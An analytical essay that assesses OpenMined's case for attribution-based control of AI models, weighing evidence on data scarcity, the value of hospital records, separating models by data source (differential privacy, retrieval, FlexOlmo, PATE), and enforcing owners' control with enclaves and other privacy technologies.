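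As of 2026, the training sets that developers disclose are still well below the estimate of 300 trillion tokens. Willison (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, which is 50 per cent more than Behemoth's total and 15 per cent of the estimate. The largest labs disclose less, so some may be closer to the limit. A developer that reaches it can still make its models larger without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off.

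### Progress since "peak data"

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world had reached "peak data". If a shortage of new data held back capability in general, progress should have slowed from about then. A rough way to check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on the index have been rising faster than before.

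That speed-up happened without any large opening of hospital archives or company files. In their position paper on non-model capability gains, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the recent progress to other sources. Since late 2024, developers have put growing resources into reinforcement learning and into pipelines that produce synthetic data, which is data generated by a model or program. The paper also describes two kinds of gain, neither of which requires a data owner's consent. The first, inference gain, comes from using extra computing power when a model answers, which reinforcement learning has made models better at. With a technique for combining many attempts at a problem, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion weights matched o3-mini, a much larger reasoning model, at its high setting. The second is systems gain. The paper's main example is Google's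 Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software.

Trask and Strahm anticipated some of this. They call synthetic data "merely a compressed form of the data it is derived from", and consider extra computing power at inference useful but not a source of sudden leaps. Their claim about synthetic data is fair when a model paraphrases its own training text, but it fails when something outside the model checks the output. Suppose a model writes a thousand programs and a test suite rejects 990 of them. The ten that pass carry information from the tests that was not in the model's training text. Trask and Strahm's own history of AI includes such a case. They count DeepMind's work on Atari games and Go among the great increases in data, and DeepMind generated that data by having programs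 play the games. The position paper is more moderate, warning that synthetic data can amplify errors and lack variety but treating it as a complement to private data.

The need for a checker also limits the method. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved capability only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding, where a program can often tell a right answer from a wrong one. A program can't check by calculation whether a patient will return to hospital within a month. Someone has to wait to find out, and the hospital then has the answer.

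Labs' spending on computing is consistent with this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Final training accounted for 23 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. These figures show that feeding text into a finished design is a small part of what makes a new model, though they don't show how much a lab would pay for more data.

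Labs have used some private data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* points out that ChatGPT's users send around 2.5 billion prompts a day. At an assumed 100 tokens each, that is about 90 trillion tokens a year, three times Behemoth's training set, although a lab may not train on all of it. Labs also pay experts to write examples. Trask and Strahm dismiss both sources as slow and incremental. If they are right, the rise in the index came mostly from something other than new human data; if they are wrong, labs can get much of the private data they need from their own users and contractors. Either way, general progress has not had to wait for outside data owners, though it might have been faster with their data.

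### What hospital records add

The better argument for premise 1 concerns jobs that benchmarks leave out, because an index built from benchmarks can't show how well a model does them. OpenMined says the data for specialised AI sits inside organisations rather than on the public web, and gives health care as its main example. Researchers at New York University have measured the value of such data in one hospital system.

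Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained the Lang1 family of models from scratch, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The training text combined 627 billion tokens from the internet with 80 billion from NYU Langone Health's notes on 11.7 million patients over twenty years. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on notes paired with known outcomes to predict five things: whether a patient would return within 30 days, whether they would die in hospital, whether they would stay long, whether an insurer would reject the claim, and how much chronic illness the patient had. Each task used data from between 88,000 and 421,000 patients.

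Jiang and colleagues scored the models by AUROC. For a yes-or-no question, this is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The models tested without fine-tuning included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Their top score on mortality was 94.2 per cent, but even the best models did badly on the other four tasks, where scores ranged from 36.6 to 71.7 per cent. After fine-tuning, the Lang1 model with 1 billion weights beat the best untuned scores by 1.7 points on mortality and 23.7 points on insurance denials.

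That larger gap reflects two advantages, because Lang1 had been trained on the hospital's outcomes as well as its notes, and its rivals had not. Jiang and colleagues tested the value of the notes more fairly by comparing Lang1 with general models fine-tuned on the same outcomes. Lang1 still beat models up to 70 times its size by 3.6 to 6.8 points. Even this test slightly favours Lang1, because memory limits let the researchers adjust only a small set of added weights in the largest rival. But Lang1 also beat a fully fine-tuned Llama of its own size, which Meta had trained on more than twenty times as much text.

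The labelled outcomes were essential. While the models were training on unlabelled notes, their scores on the five tasks stayed near chance, even as their reading comprehension improved. After fine-tuning on readmissions, a model pretrained on the notes and web text scored 7 points higher than one that started from random weights. So 80 billion tokens of private text helped, but a far smaller set of notes with known outcomes helped more. This counts against arguments based on sheer volume. It also makes the value of private data more plausible, because access to a few hundred thousand records is much easier to arrange than access to a zettabyte.

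Some of the gain carried over to another hospital, Beth Israel in Boston, whose records form a public research dataset. The table shows AUROC for predicting readmission there. Each figure has a margin of about 1.5 points.

| Fine-tuned on | Lang1, 1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.6% | 45.5% |
| Readmissions at NYU | 66.4% | 60.8% |
| Readmissions at the Boston hospital | 67.7% | 58.3% |

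Training Lang1 on the Boston hospital's own outcomes worked hardly better than training it on New York's. That is encouraging for using one hospital's data to help others, but the result covers only one task and two American hospitals. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) warns that models fine-tuned on one institution's records can do significantly worse in other health systems.

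Evidence from an earlier generation of models suggests that public medical text could not have replaced the notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models trained on hospital notes beat general models trained with a similar amount of computing power. PubMedGPT, a larger model trained on the published medical literature, did not significantly outperform much smaller models trained on notes, so reading doctors' shorthand evidently takes more than knowledge of medicine.

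A hospital can also benefit from its records without training a model on them. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested open general-purpose models on questions about patients, with each patient's record included in the input. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 96.4 per cent correctly on the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8 per cent on the longest. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 96.3 to 94.7 per cent. The longer records belonged to different patients and came with different questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. No model could reliably answer such questions without the record, however much medicine it knew, so access to the record matters more here than better training would. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of access "asset gain" when the developer cannot obtain the data. They cite earlier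 research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. However, specialised data need not be private, and they concede that outsiders cannot easily estimate how much restricted data would add.

### Where access is the limit

Lack of access to private data does not currently appear to be holding back capability in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Developers can generate problems and check the answers, and models have improved quickly without data from new owners. Training on more private text would probably help a little, but it would take a lot of computing power.

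How well a model answers questions about a particular patient or company depends almost entirely on whether it has access to the relevant records when it answers. OpenMined describes how firms already connect their own files to general models, as OpenAI's customers do with Slack and Google Drive. A data owner that distrusts outside services can run an open model on its own machines. The obstacle is then any reluctance by the owner to connect the system, which has little to do with pre-training.

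Lack of access to private data does limit predictions that depend on outcomes only an institution records, such as readmissions and rejected claims. Jiang and colleagues overcame this limit without moving the data to a lab, because the hospital system that held the data built the model itself. The main training run for the model, which has 1 billion weights, cost about $180,000. A data owner of that size needs engineers and chips more than it needs a data-sharing network.

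Smaller data owners and rarer outcomes are different, because a single owner may have too few cases to learn from. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would give a system with 11.7 million patients about 120 cases, and one a tenth of the size about 12. Better engineering at each hospital would not produce more cases, so the hospitals would have to pool what they know. They would also have to do this to find patterns that show up only across many institutions, such as a drug reaction too uncommon for one hospital to notice. Premise 1 is most convincing in these situations, but the evidence for it is also thinnest here, because Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much a second hospital's notes would have added to the first's.

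## Can a model be divided by data source without getting worse?

The simplest way for hospitals to pool what they know about a rare disease is to train one model on all their records, but nobody can then remove one hospital's contribution. Premise 2 of OpenMined's argument is that developers can avoid this by keeping a model separable by data source, without serious loss of performance. OpenMined cites several existing systems as evidence, but they differ a great deal in what a data owner can withdraw, and some don't let an owner withdraw anything after training.

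### Why ordinary training mixes sources

Training goes in steps. At each step the training program picks a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how changing each weight would change the model's error on that example. The program averages the gradients and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the standard procedure, which amounts to

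θ_new = θ − η · (1/L) · Σ g(xᵢ),

where θ is the set of weights, η the size of the step, L the number of examples in the batch and g(xᵢ) the gradient for example i.

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 0, and two hospitals each supply one number for it to match. If the numbers are 1 and 6 and the error is half the squared difference, the gradients are −1 and −6. Their average is −3.5, so a step with learning rate η = 1 moves the weight to 3.5. The numbers 2 and 5 would have moved it to the same place, so the hospitals' separate contributions can't be recovered from the new weight alone.

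Later steps mix the sources further, because the program calculates each new set of gradients at weights that both hospitals' records have already changed. Each hospital's gradients therefore depend partly on the other's records, and subtracting the first hospital's gradients at the end would not produce the model that training without its records would have produced. The only sure way to get that model is to retrain without those records.

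Federated learning doesn't solve this. *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* cites an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which accuracy fell from 98.69 to 96.29 per cent when the participants held dissimilar data. Because their models were averaged together, the participants also could not withdraw their contributions.

### Differential privacy as a filter

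Something has to sort the common patterns that OpenMined would let into shared weights from the source-specific facts it would keep outside them, and OpenMined suggests differential privacy. Abadi and colleagues define it for a randomised procedure M, such as a training run. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible results,

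Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

The δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. Without it, adding one example can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely when ε is 0.5, 7.4 times when ε is 2, and about 3,000 times when ε is 8. A smaller ε therefore gives a stricter guarantee.

To meet the definition of differential privacy, Abadi and colleagues shrink each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length, add up the gradients, and add random noise to the total. The model still learns patterns that thousands of examples share, because their gradients point in similar directions and together outweigh the noise, but the noise usually drowns out a fact that appears in only one example.

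The position paper cites a fall in accuracy from 98.3 to 90 per cent on MNIST. The 90 per cent comes from Abadi and colleagues' strictest setting, with ε at 0.5. Accuracy was 95 per cent at an ε of 2 and 97 per cent at 8, so OpenMined has, if anything, weakened its own case by overstating the loss. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where accuracy was 67, 70 and 73 per cent at ε of 2, 4 and 8, against about 80 per cent without privacy. This was the case even though part of each network was trained on a dataset that the researchers treated as public.

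Results on digit recognition are weak evidence about language models. Any handwritten 7 looks much like thousands of others, so nearly everything worth learning in MNIST is a common pattern, which the filter lets through. But people value language models partly for facts that only a few documents contain.

*VaultGemma* (2025) is a better test. Google trained this model, which has 1 billion weights, entirely under differential privacy, with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It scored 11.2 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 39.8 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of similar size. That loss could be acceptable under OpenMined's proposal, since retrieval is supposed to supply the facts. But VaultGemma also scored lower on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, with 39.1 per cent against 61.0.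 That kind of everyday sense belongs in the shared part of the model. Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. Google's team puts VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier. In return, the team could not detect any memorised training text.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what the filter blocks. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on fictional facts, some of which appeared more often than others. Without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had been shown 900 times. A strict filter therefore blocks fairly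 common facts along with rare ones.

They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For AI topics newer than the model, 37.7 per cent of its claims were accurate when it was fine-tuned without privacy, 33.8 per cent with ε at 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε at 8. Before any fine-tuning, 32.9 per cent were accurate. The difference at 16 could be chance. Where the private models lacked a fact, they wrote false statements instead of leaving a gap. A retrieval store might correct these, though Ramesh and colleagues did not test that.

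More basically, these guarantees cover one example or sequence, whereas attribution-based control works by source. A code name that a company repeats in 10,000 documents can pass the filter as easily as grammar does. The guarantee weakens roughly in proportion to the number of examples it must cover, so an owner with 1,000 sequences at an ε of 2 has an effective ε of about 2,000, which is no protection. Engineers could instead limit each owner's total contribution and add enough noise to hide it. This might work with a million owners, but with ten hospitals the noise would probably obscure most of the patterns they share.

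### Retrieval from owned databases

Retrieval gives owners the finest control, because they can remove a single document before the next answer. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a model built around retrieval. RETRO splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, a search program finds similar passages in a database of up to 2 trillion tokens, and the model uses those passages and the text that followed them to predict what comes next.

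The position paper stresses that RETRO, with 7.5 billion weights, matched GPT-3, with 175 billion. The comparison measured only how well the models predict text, and GPT-3, from 2020, was easier to match because it was trained on too little text for its size. By the rule of 20 training tokens per weight, a model that large needs 3.5 trillion tokens, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues beat it with a model that had 70 billion weights and no retrieval. A more useful result is that adding retrieval to RETRO helped about as much as giving an ordinary model ten times as many weights.

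OpenMined takes RETRO as evidence that source-specific knowledge can move out of the weights. But Borgeaud and colleagues trained the weights on the same text that filled the database, and RETRO did only slightly worse than an ordinary model with retrieval switched off, so the weights had evidently learned much of the text too. If a newspaper deleted its archive from the database, RETRO could no longer look it up, but whatever the weights had learned from it would remain. A cleaner design would train the weights only on text whose owners had agreed to permanent use and keep everything else in the database. A hospital that connects its records to a model never trained on them already has something like this.

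In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses retrieval to answer factual questions. Given only 64 training examples, it answered over 42 per cent of the questions correctly, 3 per cent better than a 540-billion-weight model fifty times its size. But retrieval works best when some passage states the answer. No passage in a hospital's files explains how to predict which patients will return within 30 days, and the NYU models learned to do this only when researchers adjusted their weights using recorded outcomes.

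### A separate expert for each owner

An owner that wants to learn from outcomes and still be able to withdraw needs its own weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) provides them through a mixture of experts, a model with several sub-networks (experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then takes a copy and adds a second expert, which starts out identical to the public one. The owner trains only the new expert on its own data and keeps the rest of the model frozen. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen expert, the new experts can later work together. Without this step, the average score in one test fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

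The router needs a list of numbers for each expert that describes the kind of text that expert suits. Each list starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and the owner adjusts it during training. A developer assembles the final model by putting the experts side by side and stacking the lists, which is the kind of concatenation OpenMined wants. An owner can withdraw by having its expert and list removed, without any retraining.

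Shi and colleagues compared a four-expert version (public text, mathematics, educational text and code) to models trained jointly on all the data. The table gives scores out of 100. BTM, the best of the earlier merging methods they tested, averages the predictions of separate models.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 35.6 |
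| BTM | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
| Joint training, same computing power, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 48.6 |
| Joint training, twice the computing power, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 54.4 |

FlexOlmo scored higher than a joint model that used the same computing power but less data, and 3.7 points lower than one that used the same data but more computing power. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on separate data sources. Separation probably lowers scores by less than 3.7 points on average, though the losses were larger in code and reasoning than in mathematics.

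The full version has a public expert and seven others, each trained on 50 billion tokens, and 37 billion weights in total. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for BTM. The abstract gives the gain over the public model as 41 per cent, but these two averages imply 24 per cent. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and barely changed its results on other tasks.

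In a larger test, the researchers added experts for mathematics and code to a version of OLMo 2 trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting FlexOlmo model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the released OLMo 2, which was trained with the same amount of computing power. However, FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computing power for each answer, which could matter more than the computing power used in training if a model has many users.

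These are the best results for premise 2, but they have limits. Most of the "closed" datasets were public or once-public text standing in for private data, and seven subject areas are much easier to tell apart than seven hospitals. An owner can also remove only a whole expert, so a hospital that wanted to remove one patient's data would have to retrain its expert. Shi and colleagues' optional final step tunes all the router's lists together on public text resembling each owner's data, which could leave a slight trace of an owner after its expert is removed. There must also be a way to ensure that whoever runs the model actually removes the expert, such as secure enclaves or encrypted computation.

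Sharing an expert can also leak data. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and tried to recover the rest. They recovered 0.7 per cent of the documents from FlexOlmo, compared with 1.6 per cent from a standalone model trained on the set and 0.1 per cent from a model not trained on it. For sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy, which would bring back the losses that Ramesh and colleagues measured.

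Later work has modified the design. *FlexMoRE* (2026) mixes in smaller, compressed experts. *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that FlexOlmo's router reveals the average summary of an owner's private documents, though that average is only the starting point for the list the owner eventually shares. *DistMoE* (2026) applies the idea to models that handle images. It reports that private experts still drift away from the public one and from each other, and adds a second training stage to correct the router.

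### Votes and averages

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) keeps data sources apart only during training. Each "teacher" model learns from its own share of the data, so a developer could train one for each data owner. The teachers vote on the answer to a question, a program adds noise to the count, and a "student" model learns from the winning answers. The position paper reports 98.5 per cent on MNIST for PATE, against 99.2 per cent without privacy, and says that the individual teachers support attribution. But attribution requires knowing how each teacher voted, which the noise is meant to hide. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) achieves an ε below 1 partly by giving the student no answer when the teachers disagree. If only one hospital in a hundred has seen a rare disease, the other 99 teachers will outvote that hospital's teacher, or the student will get no answer.

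An owner can withdraw its teacher only before the student learns from the votes. A developer could allow withdrawal at any time by skipping the student and having the teachers vote on every live question, but each vote would weaken the privacy guarantee. Under a simple bound in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), which introduced PATE, the privacy loss (ε) is about 5.8 after 100 votes and about 26 after 1,000. Later methods give tighter bounds, but a busy service might answer a thousand questions in a second.

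Git Re-Basin, another of OpenMined's examples, is even less suited to withdrawal. The units inside a neural network have no fixed order, so two networks can do the same calculation with their units shuffled. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reorders one network's units to match another's and then averages the weights. The paper merges separately trained image classifiers this way, and also gives a counterexample to the theory behind the method. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) finds a weakness in the original procedure for merging more than two networks and proposes merging them in pairs instead. Even when merging works well, it adds weights together, so it has the same addition problem.

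| Method | What an owner can withdraw | When | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Any document | Before any answer | Whatever the weights learned, if the developer also trained on it |
| FlexOlmo | Its whole expert | Before any answer | A slight trace in the router, if the developer tuned it jointly |
| PATE | Its teacher | Before the student learns | Lessons from past votes |
| Git Re-Basin | Its whole model | Before merging | Everything, unless the developer merges again without it |

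### Three hypotheses and how to test them

OpenMined admits that its three hypotheses still need testing, and none of the systems above tests all three together.

The **general separability hypothesis** is that neural networks can use privacy filters to separate common information from source-specific information. To test it, researchers could add made-up facts to a set of training text, each belonging to one owner, and train two models on that text, one of them with a filter that treats each owner's data as a unit. If the hypothesis is right, the filtered model will match the other on grammar and reasoning but reproduce the planted facts only when it has access to the owners' databases. VaultGemma's HellaSwag score suggests that a model filtered with present methods would do worse on reasoning.

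The **source-specific separability hypothesis** is that developers can divide the specific part of a model by source. The test is to switch off one owner's part and compare the result with a model that never had that owner's data. FlexOlmo should pass when it skips the joint tuning of the router, because each expert learns only from public text and its owner's data. Overlapping data is harder to handle. If two hospitals treated the same patient and one withdraws, the model may still contain information about the patient from the other. OpenMined would need to decide whether that counts as a failure.

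The **source-specific synthesizability hypothesis** is that developers can efficiently combine the separate parts. To test it, researchers would need to ask questions that no single source can answer, and compare the combined model with a jointly trained one as the number of sources rises from seven to thousands. FlexOlmo scored 47.1 on hard reasoning, while its best separate expert scored 45.4, so its parts do combine to some extent. The jointly trained model scored 54.4, which suggests that they could combine better.

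The rare disease is a severe test of this last hypothesis. If ten hospitals have 12 cases each, a pattern may be visible in all 120 cases together but not in any one hospital's 12. Ten experts that each missed the pattern can't recover it when they are run together, whereas ordinary training can find it because it combines evidence across all the cases. Retrieval might also find it by giving one model all 120 cases at once, if every hospital allowed that use. So premise 2 is hardest to satisfy where premise 1 is most convincing.

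### Tracing influence after training

A developer could instead train an undivided model in the ordinary way and use training-data attribution to work out afterwards which data mattered. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) frames this as the question of how the model would have behaved if its developer had trained it on a different subset of the data. Retraining answers this exactly but is far too expensive to repeat for every data owner.

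Influence functions approximate the answer without retraining. They estimate how much the model's error on a test question would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

influence ≈ −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

The two ∇L terms are the gradients for the test question and the training example, and H describes how the error curves around the final weights. Roughly, a training example has influence if it pushed the weights in a direction that changes the error on the test question. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it.

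TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues published in 2024, applied a method from this family to a model with 8 billion weights and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. It was the best method they compared at finding examples that changed the model's predictions, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. A royalty system would have to choose between paying the source that states a fact and paying the sources that made the model likely to produce it.

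TrackStar also shows that OpenMined overstates its objection that addition destroys the information such methods need. Although nobody can recover 1 and 6 from the number 7, a developer still has the training data and can calculate the gradients again. Outsiders have a harder time. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that data providers who want to value their contribution typically lack the access to the model that attribution requires. The protocol in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs* lets a third party check a developer's attributions with a number of retrainings that does not grow with the dataset, but fully retraining a leading model even a few times would be a heavy burden.

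Attributing predictions to data sources after the fact may therefore be enough to pay data owners, if someone trustworthy does the calculation. But it doesn't let owners keep their data from influencing a prediction, because that influence is already in the weights.

### Skills that no data owner supplied

All these methods assume that what a model knows came from somebody's data, which fits reinforcement learning poorly. Suppose a model is trained on the programs it writes that pass a set of tests. It writes them using what it learned from all its earlier sources, and the author of the tests contributes only pass or fail results. If this training teaches the model to check its work before answering, no data owner supplied that habit, and no document in a database contains it.

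Ownership is clearer for some tasks. A hospital that supplied solved cases as exercises could keep the resulting weight changes in its own expert and withdraw them later. A developer could also put all the weight changes from its own reinforcement learning into a separate expert. But switching that expert off would take the skill away from every user, and no data owner would have a claim to decide when it is switched off.

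OpenMined's position paper does not discuss reinforcement learning. The natural reply is to treat skills learned this way like grammar and arithmetic, as common knowledge in the shared part of the model. The model could still be separable by source, so premise 2 would survive the objection, but data owners would control less of the model as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. For example, an agent that had learned to find security flaws through thousands of scored attempts would keep that skill after every data owner had withdrawn.

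## Can an owner's control be enforced by secure computing?

A hospital can withdraw its expert from a FlexOlmo model only if the model's operator removes it. Retrieval has the same weakness, since an operator could secretly keep a copy of a document its owner had deleted. Premise 3 of OpenMined's argument is that engineers can enforce owners' choices by technical means, so owners need not trust the operator. Trask and Strahm call the tools for this "technically mature" and compare their overhead to that of HTTPS.

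### Five guarantees

Structured transparency, Trask and colleagues' 2020 framework, divides control over information into five guarantees. Suppose a developer's model predicts readmissions from a hospital's records on a cloud company's computers. For each guarantee, the table lists one tool and one failure the guarantee would prevent in this case.

| Guarantee | Meaning | One tool | A failure it prevents |
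|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | Homomorphic encryption | The cloud company's staff read patients' records |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from a result to the inputs | Differential privacy | Someone compares two published averages and deduces one patient's diagnosis |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where information came from | Digital signatures | Someone replaces real records with invented ones |
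| Output verification | The recipient can check how a result came about | Zero-knowledge proofs | The operator runs a cheaper model than the agreed one |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a say in changing the rules | Secure multi-party computation | The developer alone decides to reuse the records for something else |

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applied the same guarantees to AI models. It added an "edit problem" to the copy problem, which is that whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell. The hospital might therefore want proof that it is using the approved version of the model.

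People easily mistake one guarantee for another. A sealed envelope stops the postal service from reading a letter, which is input privacy, but it does not stop the recipient from inferring more than the writer meant to reveal. Privacy can also conflict with verification, as when a tax auditor has to read a company's accounts.

### One computation in a secure enclave

A secure enclave can provide several of the guarantees at once. Trask explained to Lambert how two organisations can use one without showing each other their inputs. For the hospital and the developer, the procedure would go like this:

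1. They agree on a program. It specifies what to calculate, who will receive each result, and which keys will encrypt the results.
2. The operator loads the program into the enclave. The chip calculates a hash of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a private key.
3. The hospital and the developer each calculate the hash of the program they agreed on and compare it with the signed one. They also check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. If either check fails, they send nothing.
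4. The hospital encrypts its records and the developer encrypts its weights, in such a way that only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave runs the program. The chip encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so the operator sees only scrambled data.
6. The program encrypts each result for its agreed recipient. The hospital might receive a risk score for every patient, and the developer only the model's overall accuracy.

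Steps 2 and 3 are called remote attestation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says it lets a distant user verify that an enclave is running correctly, on a genuine machine, with the expected security level. If a graphics processor (GPU) does most of the computing, as it does for language models, both it and the main processor must pass. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the manufacturer fuses the GPU's signing key into the chip, where no software can read it. NVIDIA's attestation service compares signed evidence from both processors with reference values. The parties release their secrets only after this check.

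The hardware has improved since OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask told Lambert that the H100 was then the only NVIDIA GPU with the technology, and that its drivers were unfinished. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems can protect up to eight linked GPUs as a group, which is enough to run quite large models.

An enclave could also enforce a withdrawal from FlexOlmo. The hospital would encrypt its expert and release the key only to an enclave running an approved program. To withdraw, the hospital would stop releasing the key. But NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so an enclave that already has the key could keep using the expert for weeks. Attribution-based control requires a choice for each prediction, so the program would have to check the owner's current rules before every answer, and the owners would have to make sure that the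 program they approve does this.

### Four alternatives to an enclave

**Federated learning** hides the raw records from the developer, but every participant normally receives a copy of the model, so it does little to protect the developer's weights. The participants also need their own computers and engineers, and the model may lose some accuracy.

**Secure multi-party computation** splits each input into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 9 and 15 cases of a rare disease and want to know only the total. The first splits its 12 into 5, 10 and −3, the second splits its 9 into 20, −4 and −7, and the third splits its 15 into −6, 8 and 13. Each hospital keeps one piece of its own count and sends one to each of the others, then adds up the three pieces it holds. The results are 19, 14 and 3, which add up to the correct total of 36, and no hospital has seen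 another's count.

The same example shows why input privacy isn't enough. If the first two hospitals share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from 36 and find that the third has 15 cases. No improvement in the splitting would prevent this, because the hospitals work it out from the total.

Multiplying is harder than adding because the hospitals have to exchange further messages to multiply numbers that they hold only in pieces. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, so the main overhead is network traffic. But the method gives owners very strong control. If the computation requires a piece from every owner, any of them can stop it by declining to take part, and none has to trust a chip maker.

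**Homomorphic encryption** lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the client can read. The client's question stays encrypted throughout, and the developer's weights can stay on the server. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) points out that the client doesn't have to take part in every operation, as it may have to in multi-party computation. However, the server can only add, multiply and rotate (shift the positions of) the encrypted numbers, so programmers have to rebuild every part of the language model from those three operations. The main drawback is the amount of computing power required.

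A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from the agreed model without disclosing the model's weights. The proof hides information only from the person who checks it. Whoever produces the proof still sees all the inputs, so a hospital would need another tool to keep its records from the developer. Checking a proof can be quick, but producing one takes far more computing power than the calculation alone.

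### Is the overhead like that of HTTPS?

HTTPS adds so little overhead to a web server that hardly anyone thinks about it. Trask and Strahm say the same of "these technologies", by which their essay means enclaves and all four alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with Trask's 2024 statement to Lambert that people had shown little interest in homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation because they were "so slow", whereas enclaves could run almost as fast as normal hardware.

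Measurements support him on enclaves. Confidential mode, the setting that turns a GPU into part of an enclave, barely slows the arithmetic inside the chip. The slowdown comes from encrypting data that enters or leaves the GPU or moves between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sending the GPU one instruction to start a piece of work took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.5 without it. They also imitated one step of text generation, which needs about 181 such instructions. In confidential mode, the step took 2.4 times as long when the program sent the instructions one at a time, but only 4 per cent longer when it bundled them into a single submission.

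The overhead therefore depends heavily on software, which may help explain why published figures differ so much. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, reported a modest loss on the H100 that shrank as the GPU handled more text at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200, the H100's successor. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger loss. They put the throughput gaps at 17.7 and 21.1 per cent of the slower, confidential speed. The table shows smaller falls because it divides by the normal speed.

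| Measured by | Task and hardware | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Inference on H100s | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inference on one H100, 7 billion weights | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inference on one H100, 30 billion weights | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference on one B200, software as shipped | 35–39% |
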